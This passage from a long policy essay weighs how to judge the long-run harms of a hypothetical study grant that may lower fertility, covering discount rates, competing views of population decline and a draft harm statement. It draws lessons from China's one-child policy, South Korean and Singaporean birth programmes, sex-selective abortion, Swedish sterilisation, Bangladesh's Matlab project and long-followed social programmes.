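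A liberal might reply that this argument would apply equally to ordinary social change. Societies have always changed through individual choices whose combined result nobody approved, as when people left farms or stopped going to church. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that any result is just if people start from a just position and every step is free. On this view, nobody is entitled to have other people bear children, or to have neighbours who speak a particular language. In *The Depopulation Panic* (2025), a review for *Foreign Affairs*, Jennifer Sciubba, who heads the Population Reference Bureau, raises the related worry that judging private decisions about children by their collective result can turn having children into a test of good citizenship.

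This is a strong argument against restricting people's choices, and a good reason to write the harm statement about the policy rather than the women. It is a weaker defense of the ministry. The grant is a public subsidy for one way of life, and people who choose another help pay for it, so the change isn't simply the sum of free choices. A government can respect those choices and still ask whether it should keep paying for the result.

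### Whose values to use

Cultural change is harder to judge, because the people who live with the result will have grown up with it. In the minority-language example, most of the speakers' descendants will not know the language three generations after the nurseries open, and few may miss it. An evaluator who relies on their approval will conclude that almost any successful cultural change was harmless.

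Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences offers a partial test by distinguishing wants that people adjust to their circumstances from wants that they acquire by learning. Someone who moves to the city, comes to like it, then prefers the countryside again after moving back has probably just adapted. Someone who has lived in both and prefers the city wherever they are has learned something, and their opinion deserves more weight. An evaluator could use this test on the first women to take the grant, some of whom will move home. The test won't work for people who never had the alternative.

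The opposite mistake is to treat today's values as the standard for all time. An evaluator in 1870 might have listed women voting, or couples marrying across religious lines, as long-run harms. In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist Robin Hanson says that descendants have consistently changed their values even when their ancestors disapproved, and that preventing this would take "unprecedented powers" over them. A government that used an AI adviser to screen every policy for cultural change might come closer to having such powers than it intended.

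Counting the loss of a choice as harm seems safer than counting what people choose. If people in ninety years can still learn their great-grandparents' language from fluent speakers and most decide not to, the harm is small, even if their great-grandparents would have been sad about it. But an evaluator can learn little from their lack of interest if nobody is left to teach them.

### How much later effects count

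The grant raises earnings within five years, while its costs build up over ninety. The verdict can depend entirely on the weight given to later effects. Economists usually convert a future loss into a present value:

present value = loss ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. Suppose a policy brings a gain of 10 after five years and a loss of 100 after ninety. At a 3% discount rate, the gain is worth 8.6 today and the loss 7, so the policy passes. At 1%, the gain is worth 9.5 and the loss 41, so the policy fails badly.

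It makes sense to discount future money because a government can invest a smaller sum now to pay a later bill, and because an extra pound will matter less to people if they become richer. Neither reason applies directly to wellbeing. Loneliness in old age will presumably feel as bad in ninety years as it does now.

Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing should count for less merely because it comes later. Parfit thought such discounting indefensible. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit also argued that someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a century later, is not excused because the child had not yet been born.

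Defenders of discounting reply that the later people may never exist, since a catastrophe could come first. This supports only a low rate. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1% a year for this reason, and at that rate a loss of 100 in 90 years still counts as 91. Defenders also argue that people reasonably care more about their own children than about strangers in the next century, and that a democratic government should reflect what its citizens care about. Some fear that without discounting, the interests of future people would far outweigh those of people alive now. Hauser notes that strong altruism and low discount rates together make the value of welfare across many generations extremely large, and a planner could use that to justify almost any sacrifice today.

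Each of these concerns is real, but discounting future harms by a fixed yearly percentage is a crude way to deal with them. If a forecast is doubtful, the evaluator can multiply the harm by its probability. Doubt also doesn't grow at a steady rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the prediction that a resource will have run out is more likely to be true of the distant future than of the near future. Caring about one's own children doesn't explain why a stranger born in 2110 should matter less than one born in 2090. If there is a limit to what the present generation must give up, the government can state that limit openly.

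For the study grant, the evaluator should report births and family sizes without discounting, and show monetary amounts discounted at both 1% and 3%. A minister can then see whether the recommendation depends on the discount rate.

### Is a falling population a harm?

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso think that population decline is a harm, at least if it continues generation after generation. Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, interviewed them about their book *After the Spike*. Their main argument is that more people make more discoveries, which benefit everyone born later. A child who swallows an antibiotic pill uses up the pill but not the formula. Spears doubts that the world would have today's knowledge if its population had stayed at the one billion of 1800. They also believe that good lives are valuable in themselves, so a future with fewer of them contains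 less good. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, add that a small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. They want the population to stabilise eventually, and they don't think anyone should be forced to have children.

The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) lists more immediate dangers, including an economy that shrinks because it has fewer workers, savers and spenders. It also compares the Black Death, which cut western Europe's population by 4% or more a year, with the decline in Moldova, whose population has fallen by roughly 1% a year since 2000. Births in the study-grant country would fall by about 0.8% a year with the grant and 0.5% without it, slowly enough to leave time to adapt.

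Nandita Bajaj, who directs the campaign group Population Balance, argues in IPS's *The Most Appropriate Response to Falling Birthrates?* (2026) that governments should welcome falling birth rates. Bajaj says that birth rates fall because women gain control over their lives, and that a study of 136 countries found this whether economies were growing or shrinking. About 121 million pregnancies a year worldwide are still unintended. Bajaj expects lower fertility to narrow the pay gap between men and women and improve conditions for workers. In a journal article, Bajaj and a co-author also describe population growth as a major cause of environmental crises. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and the economist Adair Turner have each argued that lower birth rates have economic advantages.

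Spears and Geruso have the stronger argument on climate change. Emissions need to fall in the next few decades, while the world's population will still be growing. Geruso compares the problem to leaded petrol, which the United States dealt with by removing the lead, not by having fewer drivers. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) likewise concludes that the benefits are far smaller than many people believe. The study-grant country would have 7.8 million people after one generation with the grant and 8.0 million without it, a difference of less than 3%. By the third generation the gap is 15%, which might matter for land and wildlife but comes too late to help much with the climate.

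The argument about women's freedom is more evenly balanced. Spears points out that India's fertility is below replacement level although only 40% of women are in the labour force, and that South Korea has both the lowest birth rate and the widest pay gap among rich countries. Low fertility is therefore not a reliable sign that women are free. But Bajaj's argument suggests measuring whether women have the number of children they want. If the grant lets women stop at one child when their families would have pushed them to have three, it has increased their freedom. If the women wanted two and found at thirty-eight that a small flat and a late career left room for only one, that measure counts against the grant.

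The remaining question is whether it is a loss when people who would have had good lives are never born. Measurement cannot answer this, so the statement has to include an explicit assumption about it.

### Losses that nobody can undo

People who disagree about what counts as harm to future generations can still agree to be especially careful about irreversible losses, partly because being able to reverse a mistake lowers the expected loss. Suppose a policy brings a benefit of 10 and has a one-in-four chance of causing a harm of 80. If the government can detect the problem early and reverse it, losing only 8, the expected loss is 2 and the policy is worth trying. If it can't, the expected loss is 20, which is more than the benefit. This argument works for any account of harm, as long as there is some chance of being wrong.

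Several moral views also give reasons to object to a permanent loss of options. On a total view, a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one because it affects every later generation. A defender of rights will object if later people have too few options left for a decent life. Liberals who trust free choice have reason to object when one generation's choices remove the next generation's. Even someone who welcomes smaller families can want women in 2100 to be able to have larger ones. Anyone who worries about freezing today's values should want later people to be able to reject them, including by returning to older ones.

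This agreement has limits. Almost every policy is irreversible in some way, if only because it changes who is born, and refusing the grant would also permanently close off some students' careers. "Keep options open" is therefore too vague to use as a test. The evaluator has to name the option, such as a community of fluent speakers or a ministry that can still write its own policy, and say what people would give up to keep it.

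### A written statement for the study grant

A usable statement can fit on one page. For the study grant it might read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Completed fertility of each cohort offered the grant, with separate figures for childlessness and for family size among mothers. Also the gap between the number of children women wanted at eighteen, before the offer, and the number they had. |
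| Baseline | Completed fertility without the grant, estimated at 1.8 and corrected later using a comparison group (people or places kept without the policy, ideally by lot). |
| Threshold | A fall of 0.1 or more below the baseline. |
| Horizon | Ninety years, or three generations. The first cohort's result arrives after about 27 years. |
| Views on which it is a harm | Total view: yes, unless the grant makes later lives much better. Average view: only if it lowers average wellbeing. Person-affecting view: yes for people alive at the launch whose pensions suffer, but not for those who owe their existence to the grant. Rights-based view: only if living standards or care fall below a stated minimum. Reproductive freedom: yes if women have fewer children than they wanted. |
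| Reversibility | Partial. Ending the grant protects new cohorts, but women past childbearing age can't make up the lost births, and fertility may not recover. |

The outcome has two parts because Geruso and Spears found that both rising childlessness and smaller families among parents have lowered completed fertility, and the two may need different remedies. The threshold is a political choice. A fall of 0.1 children per woman, if it persists, reduces annual births by 16% after three generations. Since only half of each cohort takes the grant, that fall corresponds to 0.2 fewer children for each woman who does.

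The ministry should write the statement itself or ask people independent of the AI adviser to do so. The adviser could help find outcomes the ministry has missed, but if it also chose the threshold, any blind spot in its advice would probably reappear in the test. The ministry should date and publish the statement before testing begins. Later officials may have good reasons to change it, and should publish those reasons next to the original wording.

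## Population programmes and what their advisers missed

Few governments have written down in advance what would count as harm. China, South Korea and Singapore set targets for reducing births, but none appears to have said what birth rate would be too low. Their programmes began about fifty or sixty years ago, so there has been time to compare the advice with what happened. There has also been time to do this for Sweden's sterilisation laws, the spread of sex-selective abortion, and a family-planning project that turned out well in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh.

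Some of these harms were immediate. China's one-child policy was coercive from the first day, and Swedish officials often pressured people into consenting. These cases still matter to someone checking an AI adviser, because capable people accepted advice that fairly simple checks would have given them reason to doubt.

### China: trust in a computer model

Song Jian, the leading scientific advocate of the one-child policy, worked on missiles. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) reports that he trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and had the backing of Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. In 1978 Song attended a congress on automatic control in Helsinki where, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a Dutch professor told him about *The Limits to Growth*. This 1972 book, written for the Club of Rome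 think tank, forecast collapse as population outran resources.

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Song's group treated the population as such a system. In simplified form, their model calculates births like this:

births in year t = β(t) × Σ h(a) × W(a, t)

W(a, t) is the number of women aged a in year t, and h(a) is the share of childbearing that happens at that age. The shares add up to 1, so β is the total fertility rate. Each year the survivors move up one age group and the calculation repeats. An engineer would call β the control variable, because one can pick a population target and solve for the β that reaches it. The equation leaves out what couples want and what they might do when officials try to change β.

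The group projected that if women kept having three children each, China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080. The arithmetic was sound, since each generation would be 3/2.1, or 1.43, times the size of the last. A century contains about 3.7 generations of 27 years, so the 975 million people of 1980 would become about 3.7 billion, and population momentum would add more. The group also claimed that China's ideal population in 2080 was 700 million or less, which would require a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than two.

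Song presented these results at important population meetings. Marketplace (2010) reports the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's account that he "wowed" the audience with computer projections. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how he "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. Whyte, Wang and Cai's *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) gives the model a somewhat smaller role. The leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978 because it wanted income per person to grow faster, and the projections gave it a scientific-sounding reason. Either way, Song's computers and connections let him dominate the argument with professional demographers.

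The weakest assumption was that fertility would stay at three children per woman. That figure came from a 1975 survey, in a decade when fertility fell from almost six to 2.7 or 2.8. It was also too low, since better data later put fertility in 1975 at about 3.6. Song and a co-author said in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection. By the arithmetic above, the higher figure would nearly double the projected population after a hundred years, so their claim was a reason to check the projection.

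The planners also misjudged how people would respond. The authorities relaxed the late-marriage rules of the 1970s because they thought it no longer mattered when people married if each couple could have only one child. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, and fertility rose in 1981 and 1982, partly because couples were having children earlier.

Under China's one-child policy, officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations, confined those who resisted, and imposed ruinous fines. In 1983 alone, the country carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Coercion had already begun in the early 1970s under a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which demanded later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Since nobody was asked to consent, the one-child policy shows little about how voluntary advice goes wrong, but a good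 deal about what can happen when leaders trust a model that the people around them can't check.

The early results were poor even by the planners' own standard. Fertility fluctuated through most of the 1980s and began a sustained fall only towards the end of the decade, reaching about 1.4 or 1.5 births per woman by the early 2010s. China announced the end of the one-child policy in October 2015, but births did not recover. The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026) puts China's 2025 birth rate at 5.6 per 1,000 people, not far above South Korea's 5.0.

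In 1979 the Chinese scholar Liang Zhongtang proposed an alternative to the one-child policy, a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births. The demographer John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that this would have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. They also warned that the one-child policy could undermine families' ability to care for the old, but it lasted another thirty years.

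Independent demographers could have rerun the projection with fertility continuing to fall, as it already was, and the total would not have reached 4.3 billion. They could also have asked for the projected age structure, not just the total. By the pension arithmetic used for the study grant, one child per woman leaves each worker supporting 2.1 pensioners.

### How many births did it prevent?

Chinese officials have long said that birth limits prevented 400 million births. The figure is based on a study for the state birth-planning commission, in which researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. They counted the gap between the line and the actual rates as 338 million prevented births. A straight line was a strange choice, since the birth rate had swung from 18 per thousand in 1961, during a famine, to 43 in 1963. Officials later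 raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited all the prevented births to the one-child policy.

Whyte and colleagues call that claim "entirely bogus". They point out that at least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy. They also found that in 16 countries with birth rates similar to China's in 1970, the average rate had fallen to 22 per thousand by 1998, whereas the official study assumed that China's would still have been 28.

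Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, defended a number of about that size. He projected China's population forward from 1970 as if its fertility had followed the path of other countries, including the 16 his critics had used. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, reported calls for the journal to withdraw the paper. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, then reran his calculation with different assumptions.

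| Policy in question | Baseline | People or births averted by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All birth limits since 1970 | Fertility falls as in Vietnam | 360 million |
| All birth limits since 1970 | Fertility falls as in the 16 countries | 520 million |
| All birth limits since 1970 | Fertility falls as in India | 940 million |
| One-child policy only | Fertility returns to the 16-country path | 400 million |
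| One-child policy only | Fertility rebounds to a little over three | 130–239 million |

The first four rows are Goodkind's estimates and the last is his critics' recalculation. The critics found that fertility would have had to jump from 2.8 to 4.6 in a single year for the one-child policy alone to account for 400 million. They also reject the baseline, because without a one-child limit China would probably have kept the two-child rules of the 1970s rather than given up birth control altogether.

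Goodkind plausibly argues that fertility was likely to rise around 1980 in any case, because couples could marry earlier and the break-up of collective farms weakened the officials who enforced birth limits. He also has good reason to doubt surveys in which Chinese parents say they want only one child, since decades of those limits may have shaped that preference.

The critics have the better baseline for the decision China's leaders faced in 1980, because the realistic alternative was a milder policy. Stuart Gietel-Basten, one of those critics, later helped estimate the policy's effect using a "synthetic China", a weighted mix of other countries. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) found that the 1970s campaign lowered fertility much more than the one-child policy did. But Wang and colleagues stress that a policy can have a modest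 effect on a country's population and still do enormous damage to the people it is used against.

Skilled demographers can look back over 45 years and still differ by a factor of three. This is mainly because nobody fixed the baseline at the start, not because of the census data.

### South Korea and Singapore: no point at which to stop

South Korea's government started its family-planning programme in 1962 as part of its plans for economic growth. Women were having about six children each, and the population was growing by almost 3% a year. The programme relied mainly on persuasion and free or cheap contraception, but it also offered incentives, such as moving couples up the queue for public housing if they accepted sterilisation after one or two children.

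South Korea's population programme did very well by its own measures. Between 1965 and 1985, contraceptive use among married women rose from 9% to 70%. Fertility reached replacement level in 1983 and fell to 1.74 children per woman a year later, according to PRB's *Did South Korea's Population Policy Work Too Well?*. The government left the programme as it was, and a poster from the 1980s warned that "even two children per family are too many for our crowded country". The population was still growing because of population momentum, and almost everyone still had children, so few people saw a reason to stop.

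Late or inaccurate figures may have contributed. A Korean review, *Current Status and Future Prospects of the Population Control Policy in Korea* (1988), gave a total fertility rate of 2.0 for 1985, but the later series has 1.67. A reader would have thought the country had just reached its target, when fertility was already well below it.

The South Korean government dropped population control in 1996, thirteen years after fertility reached replacement level. The fertility rate kept falling, to 1.08 in 2005 and 0.72 in 2023. It has since risen to 0.80 in 2025 and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Researchers at KIHASA, a government institute, attribute the rise that began in 2024 to more women in their early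 thirties and a possible catch-up in marriages and births postponed during the pandemic. Only the catch-up would raise the fertility rate, so part of that rise may be temporary. Even 0.9 is less than half of replacement level.

Singapore put more pressure on parents. Its programme began in 1965, just after independence, when the health minister described an overcrowded island whose survival depended on "quality and not quantity". From the early 1970s, larger families paid higher hospital fees for later births and got less tax relief. Parents with four or more children had lower priority for public housing, and their younger children had lower priority for primary school places. *From "Stop at two!" to "Have three if you can afford it!"* (Wagner, 1990) gives total fertility rates of 4.66 in 1965, 2.07 in 1975 and 1.44 in 1986. The government changed course in March 1987, twelve years after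 reaching its goal, and offered tax relief for larger families.

The best-known warning came from the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, in 1983, but he was worried specifically that educated women were having too few children. Some of the new tax relief therefore went only to working mothers with school qualifications, and Wagner reports that people widely considered this unfair.

Singapore's government hoped to return fertility to replacement level by 1995. Fertility reached 1.98 in 1988, a dragon year, which many Chinese families consider lucky for a birth, but it soon fell again. It was 0.87 in 2025, down from 0.97 in 2024 (SingStat, *Latest News & Data*, 2026). At that rate, 100 residents will have 44 children and 19 grandchildren, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told parliament (Bernama, *Singapore Fertility Rate Drops To New Low In 2025*, 2026). Gan expects the number of citizens to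 start shrinking by the early 2040s without new measures (China Daily, *Singapore fertility rate posts ‘significant’ drop to record low*, 2026).

The programmes are not to blame for all of this. According to UN estimates in Subwiki's *Fertility in Singapore*, the total fertility rate had already dropped from 6.4 in 1957 to 4.4 in 1965, before the programme could have had any effect. Over the next ten years it dropped to about 2.3. The rate fell by roughly 0.26 children per woman a year before the programme and 0.21 a year after it began, but in percentage terms the fall sped up, from just under 5% a year to just over 6%.

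Singapore's programme was about family size, but marriage changed too. The share of Singaporean women aged 30 to 34 who were unmarried rose from 4% in 1957 to almost 20% in 1988. In South Korea, the 1988 review gave the programme most of the credit for lower fertility. But Cho, writing after fertility had kept falling for a decade without the programme, also credited social and economic change. The programmes probably sped up an existing decline somewhat. They can't explain why fertility is so low now, decades after both governments ended them.

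The two governments could have controlled how long their programmes lasted. A rule ending each programme when fertility reached replacement level, unless the legislature renewed it, would have required almost no resources. It would also have forced someone to look at fertility rather than total population, and to ask whether the rate was likely to stay at that level. Women who were twenty when South Korea reached replacement level were thirty-three by the time the government stopped encouraging small families. Governments in the region now spend heavily to encourage births, and Tokyo runs an AI matchmaking service.

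### Sex-selective abortion

Many of the Korean women now having children were born in the early 1990s, when sex-selective abortion was at its height. No government recommended it as policy. Ultrasound clinics let couples learn a baby's sex before birth, and couples who wanted a son used them.

In 1975, a team of doctors at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi recommended prenatal sex tests, suggesting they would spare couples from having one child after another while they waited for a boy. The argument was reasonable on its own terms, since parents got the son they wanted, the family stayed small, and fewer girls grew up unwanted. Consent was not always free, because many women were under pressure from husbands and in-laws, but plenty of couples made the choice together.

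Around 105 boys are naturally born for every 100 girls. The ratios in Asia moved far from that.

| Country | Peak (boys per 100 girls) | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 116.5 in 1990 | 106 in 2007, about 105 now |
| China | about 121 in 2004 | 111 in 2020 |
| India | about 111 in 2011 | about 108 in 2019–21 |

When South Korea's sex ratio at birth was most skewed, about one in ten of the girls expected from the number of boys was missing. At China's peak, more than one in eight was missing. Most couples had not selected their children's sex. In South Korea, the ratio for first children was close to normal, but among third children in 1993 there were about two boys for every girl.

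Smaller families made the problem worse, and a planner could have worked this out in advance. If boys and girls are about equally likely, a couple with six children has less than a 2% chance of having no son. With two children the chance is 25%, and with one it is 50%. A programme that persuades couples to stop at two children therefore gives many more of them a reason to use a sex test, unless they stop caring so much about sons. China's rules added to this. From the mid-1980s, most rural couples could have a second child only if the first was a girl, so the second pregnancy was their last chance to have a son. Wang and colleagues report that places that tried a two-child limit avoided the sharp rise in the sex ratio.

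Women's groups in India began protesting against the tests around 1980. Maharashtra banned them in 1988, and a national law followed in 1994. The economist Amartya Sen brought the issue to a worldwide audience in 1990 with an essay estimating that more than 100 million women were missing, including girls and women who had died of neglect and those never born.

South Korea banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987, but the sex ratio remained high for years afterwards. A decline in the desire for sons seems to have mattered more. Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta examined Korean surveys in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (2007) and found that the preference weakened throughout society, including among groups whose education and income had changed little. They concluded that the sex ratio rose while son preference was already falling, because the technology for acting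 on that preference was improving.

This is an encouraging example of a society correcting itself in less than twenty years. The harm was easy to measure, which may have helped. Unlike completed fertility, a sex ratio can be calculated as soon as a year's births have been registered, and a breakdown by birth order would have shown the problem almost at once. But the correction did nothing for people already born. Men born in 1990 are now thirty-six, and there are still too few women their age for all of them to marry.

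### Sweden: a signature under pressure

Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, more than nine in ten of them women. A 1934 law let doctors operate without consent on people judged legally incompetent. A broader 1941 law covered people who could give consent and required them to sign an application.

Scientists and social reformers both supported Sweden's sterilisation policy. The country had founded a State Institute for Racial Biology in 1922, and Alva and Gunnar Myrdal accepted sterilisation of the "unfit" in *Crisis in the Population Question* (1934), a book better known for proposing generous support for families. Supporters usually argued that low intelligence and mental illness were hereditary and that the people affected would make poor parents.

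Much of Sweden's sterilisation programme was officially voluntary. But officials could require people to sign a consent form before they could leave an institution, get an abortion or marry. Someone counting signed forms would have concluded that thousands of people wanted to be sterilised. The programme got little press or public attention until 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about it in *Dagens Nyheter*. The government then set up a commission, which estimated in 2000 that about 21,000 people had been sterilised by force and another 6,000 pressed into agreeing. Sweden paid survivors 175,000 kronor each.

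The hereditary argument had failed a simple test before Sweden passed either law. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit a particular gene from both parents. Most carriers have one copy and are healthy, so sterilising the people who are affected leaves nearly all the copies in the population. If q is the share of copies of the gene that cause the condition, then after n generations it falls to

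q ÷ (1 + nq)

A recessive condition that affects 1% of people has an allele frequency (q) of 0.1. Even if doctors sterilised every affected person, halving the number of cases would take about four generations, or 120 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917 and found that reducing cases to one in 100,000 people would take more than 8,000 years. Gunnar Dahlberg, who took over the Swedish institute in 1936, was sceptical of racial hygiene. By then the case for sterilisation rested increasingly on social grounds, such as whether someone could look after children, and the genetics mattered less to the officials making decisions.

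A better check on consent is to ask what happens to people who say no. If refusing means losing their freedom or a medical treatment, their signature is poor evidence of what they want. The study grant passes this test at launch, because a student who refuses loses only the money. It might fail twenty years later if universities had started to reserve housing for students with grants.

### Matlab: a programme that worked

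In October 1977, a research centre now called icddr,b began offering family planning to about half the villages in Matlab. It recorded births, deaths and migration there and in the remaining villages, which had only the ordinary government services. The two areas together had around 180,000 people. They were similar beforehand, so the remaining villages could serve as a comparison group even though the researchers hadn't assigned villages at random.

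An earlier scheme in Matlab had mostly handed out pills and condoms door to door. Many women tried them and then stopped. In the new programme, local women trained as health workers visited every married woman about once a fortnight. They offered a choice of methods, helped with side effects and came back if a woman changed her mind. Over the following years the programme added vaccinations and other care for mothers and children. A woman could refuse contraception and still get the other care.

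*Family Planning as an Investment in Development* (2007), by Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz, compares 141 villages, some with the programme and some without. By 1982, fertility was about 15% lower in the programme villages, and the difference lasted until 1996. By then, women in the programme villages were also healthier and earned more, and their children had better health and schooling. Tania Barham (2012) found that children who had been eligible for the health services scored about 0.39 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests at ages eight to fourteen, a large effect for a public programme.

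In the longest follow-up, *Thirty-five Years Later* (2021), Barham and colleagues traced women from both areas to 2012. Those from the programme area had had fewer children, as expected, but they were no better off economically and no healthier, and on some measures their health was slightly worse. So the lasting benefits went mainly to the children, and some of the gains their mothers had made after twenty years had apparently disappeared after thirty-five years. These comparisons also cannot easily separate the effect of contraception from that of vaccines, since the same villages got both.

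Even so, Matlab was a good programme, because it gave women something they wanted and their children did better. An evaluator who rejects every population policy would have rejected it.

The harm statement for the study grant, applied mechanically, would also count the fertility decline in Matlab as harm, because its threshold is a fall of 0.1 children per woman. Women in Matlab were having about six children, so a 15% reduction is about 0.9, or nine times the threshold. The threshold makes sense for a country at 1.8, where women may already have fewer children than they want, but not where fertility is three times replacement level and many women want fewer children. Anyone reusing a harm statement from another country has to reset it from the local starting point.

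### Warning signs, and which ones Matlab shares

Some of the things that look worst about the failed programmes were true of Matlab as well.

| Warning sign | Where it appears | In Matlab? |
|---|---|---|
| Planners feared population growth and wanted fewer births | China, South Korea, Singapore | Yes |
| Experts designed the programme with little say for the people affected | China, Singapore, Sweden | Largely |
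| Managers judged success by uptake or births | China, South Korea, Singapore | Partly, but researchers also followed health and schooling |
| People lost something important by refusing | China, Singapore, Sweden | No |
| Nobody kept a proper comparison group | All five | No |
| Nobody set a level at which to stop | South Korea, Singapore | Yes, but fertility was far above replacement |

The first two signs are poor grounds for rejecting advice. In the 1970s, fear of overpopulation produced both Song's projections and much of the foreign money for family planning in Bangladesh, so a reviewer would have found the two hard to tell apart by motive. They differ much more clearly in what people lost by refusing and in whether there was a comparison group. But these are six well-known cases, and other failures may have looked fine on both counts.

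A missing stopping point seems to matter most when a programme is close to its goal. It hardly mattered in Matlab in 1977, but in South Korea it became important within about twenty years. Fertility in the study-grant country is already below replacement level, so the ministry needs a stopping point from the first year. If it offers the grant to everyone at once, it will also have no comparison group. On this evidence, those two gaps are stronger reasons to send the advice back than the grant's possible effect on births.

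A test of AI advisers that uses these cases should include Matlab, because without it an adviser that objected to every population programme would get a perfect score.

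## Social programmes judged decades later

The Matlab programme looked better after twenty years than after thirty-five, at least for the mothers. Researchers have followed a few other social programmes long enough to compare early results with late ones. In three of the cases below, a coin toss or a lottery determined who was in the comparison group. These cases can help a ministry decide how far to trust a favourable evaluation made five years into a programme.

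### Cambridge-Somerville: harm after thirty years

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, believed that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble, and he wanted proof. In the late 1930s his staff selected 650 boys aged five to thirteen from working-class districts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics and paired similar boys (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor.

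From 1939 to 1945 the counsellors visited about twice a month. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent some to summer camp and advised their families. The average boy took part for five and a half years. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942, but when staff dropped a boy from the programme, they also dropped his partner from the comparison group.

The first two follow-ups found only differences that chance could easily explain. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that 96 of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court by 1948, compared with 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 of the boys with counsellors and 95 of the others had been convicted of serious crimes.

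In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced 494 of the 506 men, then aged about forty-seven. The men who had had counsellors were more likely than the others to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to hold low-status jobs and to have died before thirty-five. Among men with at least one conviction, those who had had counsellors were more likely to have another. They had not done better on any outcome (Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*). McCord had expected to find benefits and redid the whole analysis (Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*). After publication, she got hostile phone calls, and people shouted at her in public (Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback*).

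McCord found some support for two explanations. The first is that the counsellors may have led boys to expect more help and success than they later got, leaving them disappointed. The second is that boys inclined to misbehave could impress and teach one another at the summer camps. Much of the harm appeared among the boys who had gone to camp, but the counsellors chose who went and may have chosen boys who were already heading for trouble. Longer treatment was also associated with more harm, but counsellors may have stayed longest with the families in most difficulty.

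The size of the harm is also uncertain. By chance, the untreated boys had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 background measures. For example, 23% of them had an absent father, compared with 31% of the treated boys. The finding about further convictions covers only men who already had one, so it no longer compares the two groups formed by coin toss.

By the end of 2017, 231 of the treated men and 215 of the others had died. Welsh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in mortality and concluded that the earlier effect had not persisted. They still estimated that the treated men's risk of dying at any given age was 18% higher, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher, a range consistent with either no effect or a serious increase. The safest conclusion is that years of friendly attention brought no measurable benefit and may well have done harm.

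### Tennessee: gains that became losses

Tennessee offers children from low-income families a free year of pre-kindergarten, a school-based class for four-year-olds. In 2009 and 2010, some sites had more applicants than places and admitted children at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 children from 79 of these sites until sixth grade, when they were about twelve (*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, 2022).

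At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended were ahead of the other children on tests of early literacy, language and maths. A year later, most of that lead had gone. In third grade they scored lower than the others on state tests, significantly so in maths and science, and the negative effects were strongest in sixth grade. They also had more disciplinary infractions, worse attendance and more special-education placements.

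The sixth-grade results are harder to dismiss than the early gains because they come from state records on nearly everyone in the lottery. The early gains come from 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, and in the first year only 24% of parents agreed. Durkin and colleagues issued a correction because two supplementary tables used a version of the data with the treated and untreated children swapped. An evaluator who finds a surprising reversal should first check whether the groups were swapped.

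Nobody has established why the programme did harm. It met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute recommended at the time, so it was not obviously a bad programme. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report, in *A state-funded pre-K program led to significantly negative effects for kids*, that the kinds of pre-kindergarten poor children attend are bad for them in the long term. Among non-attending children whose parents gave interviews, 63% had stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer, and most of the rest had gone to other preschools. The trial therefore compared the programme with what families would otherwise have arranged. This is the comparison a government needs, but the result might differ in a place where the alternatives are worse.

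*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a lottery study of Boston's public preschools. Children who won places scored no differently on elementary-school tests from those who didn't, but they got more education as adults. The Tennessee children are now about twenty-one, so their adult outcomes could still differ from what their sixth-grade test scores suggest.

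### Quebec: a harm that showed early, on some measures

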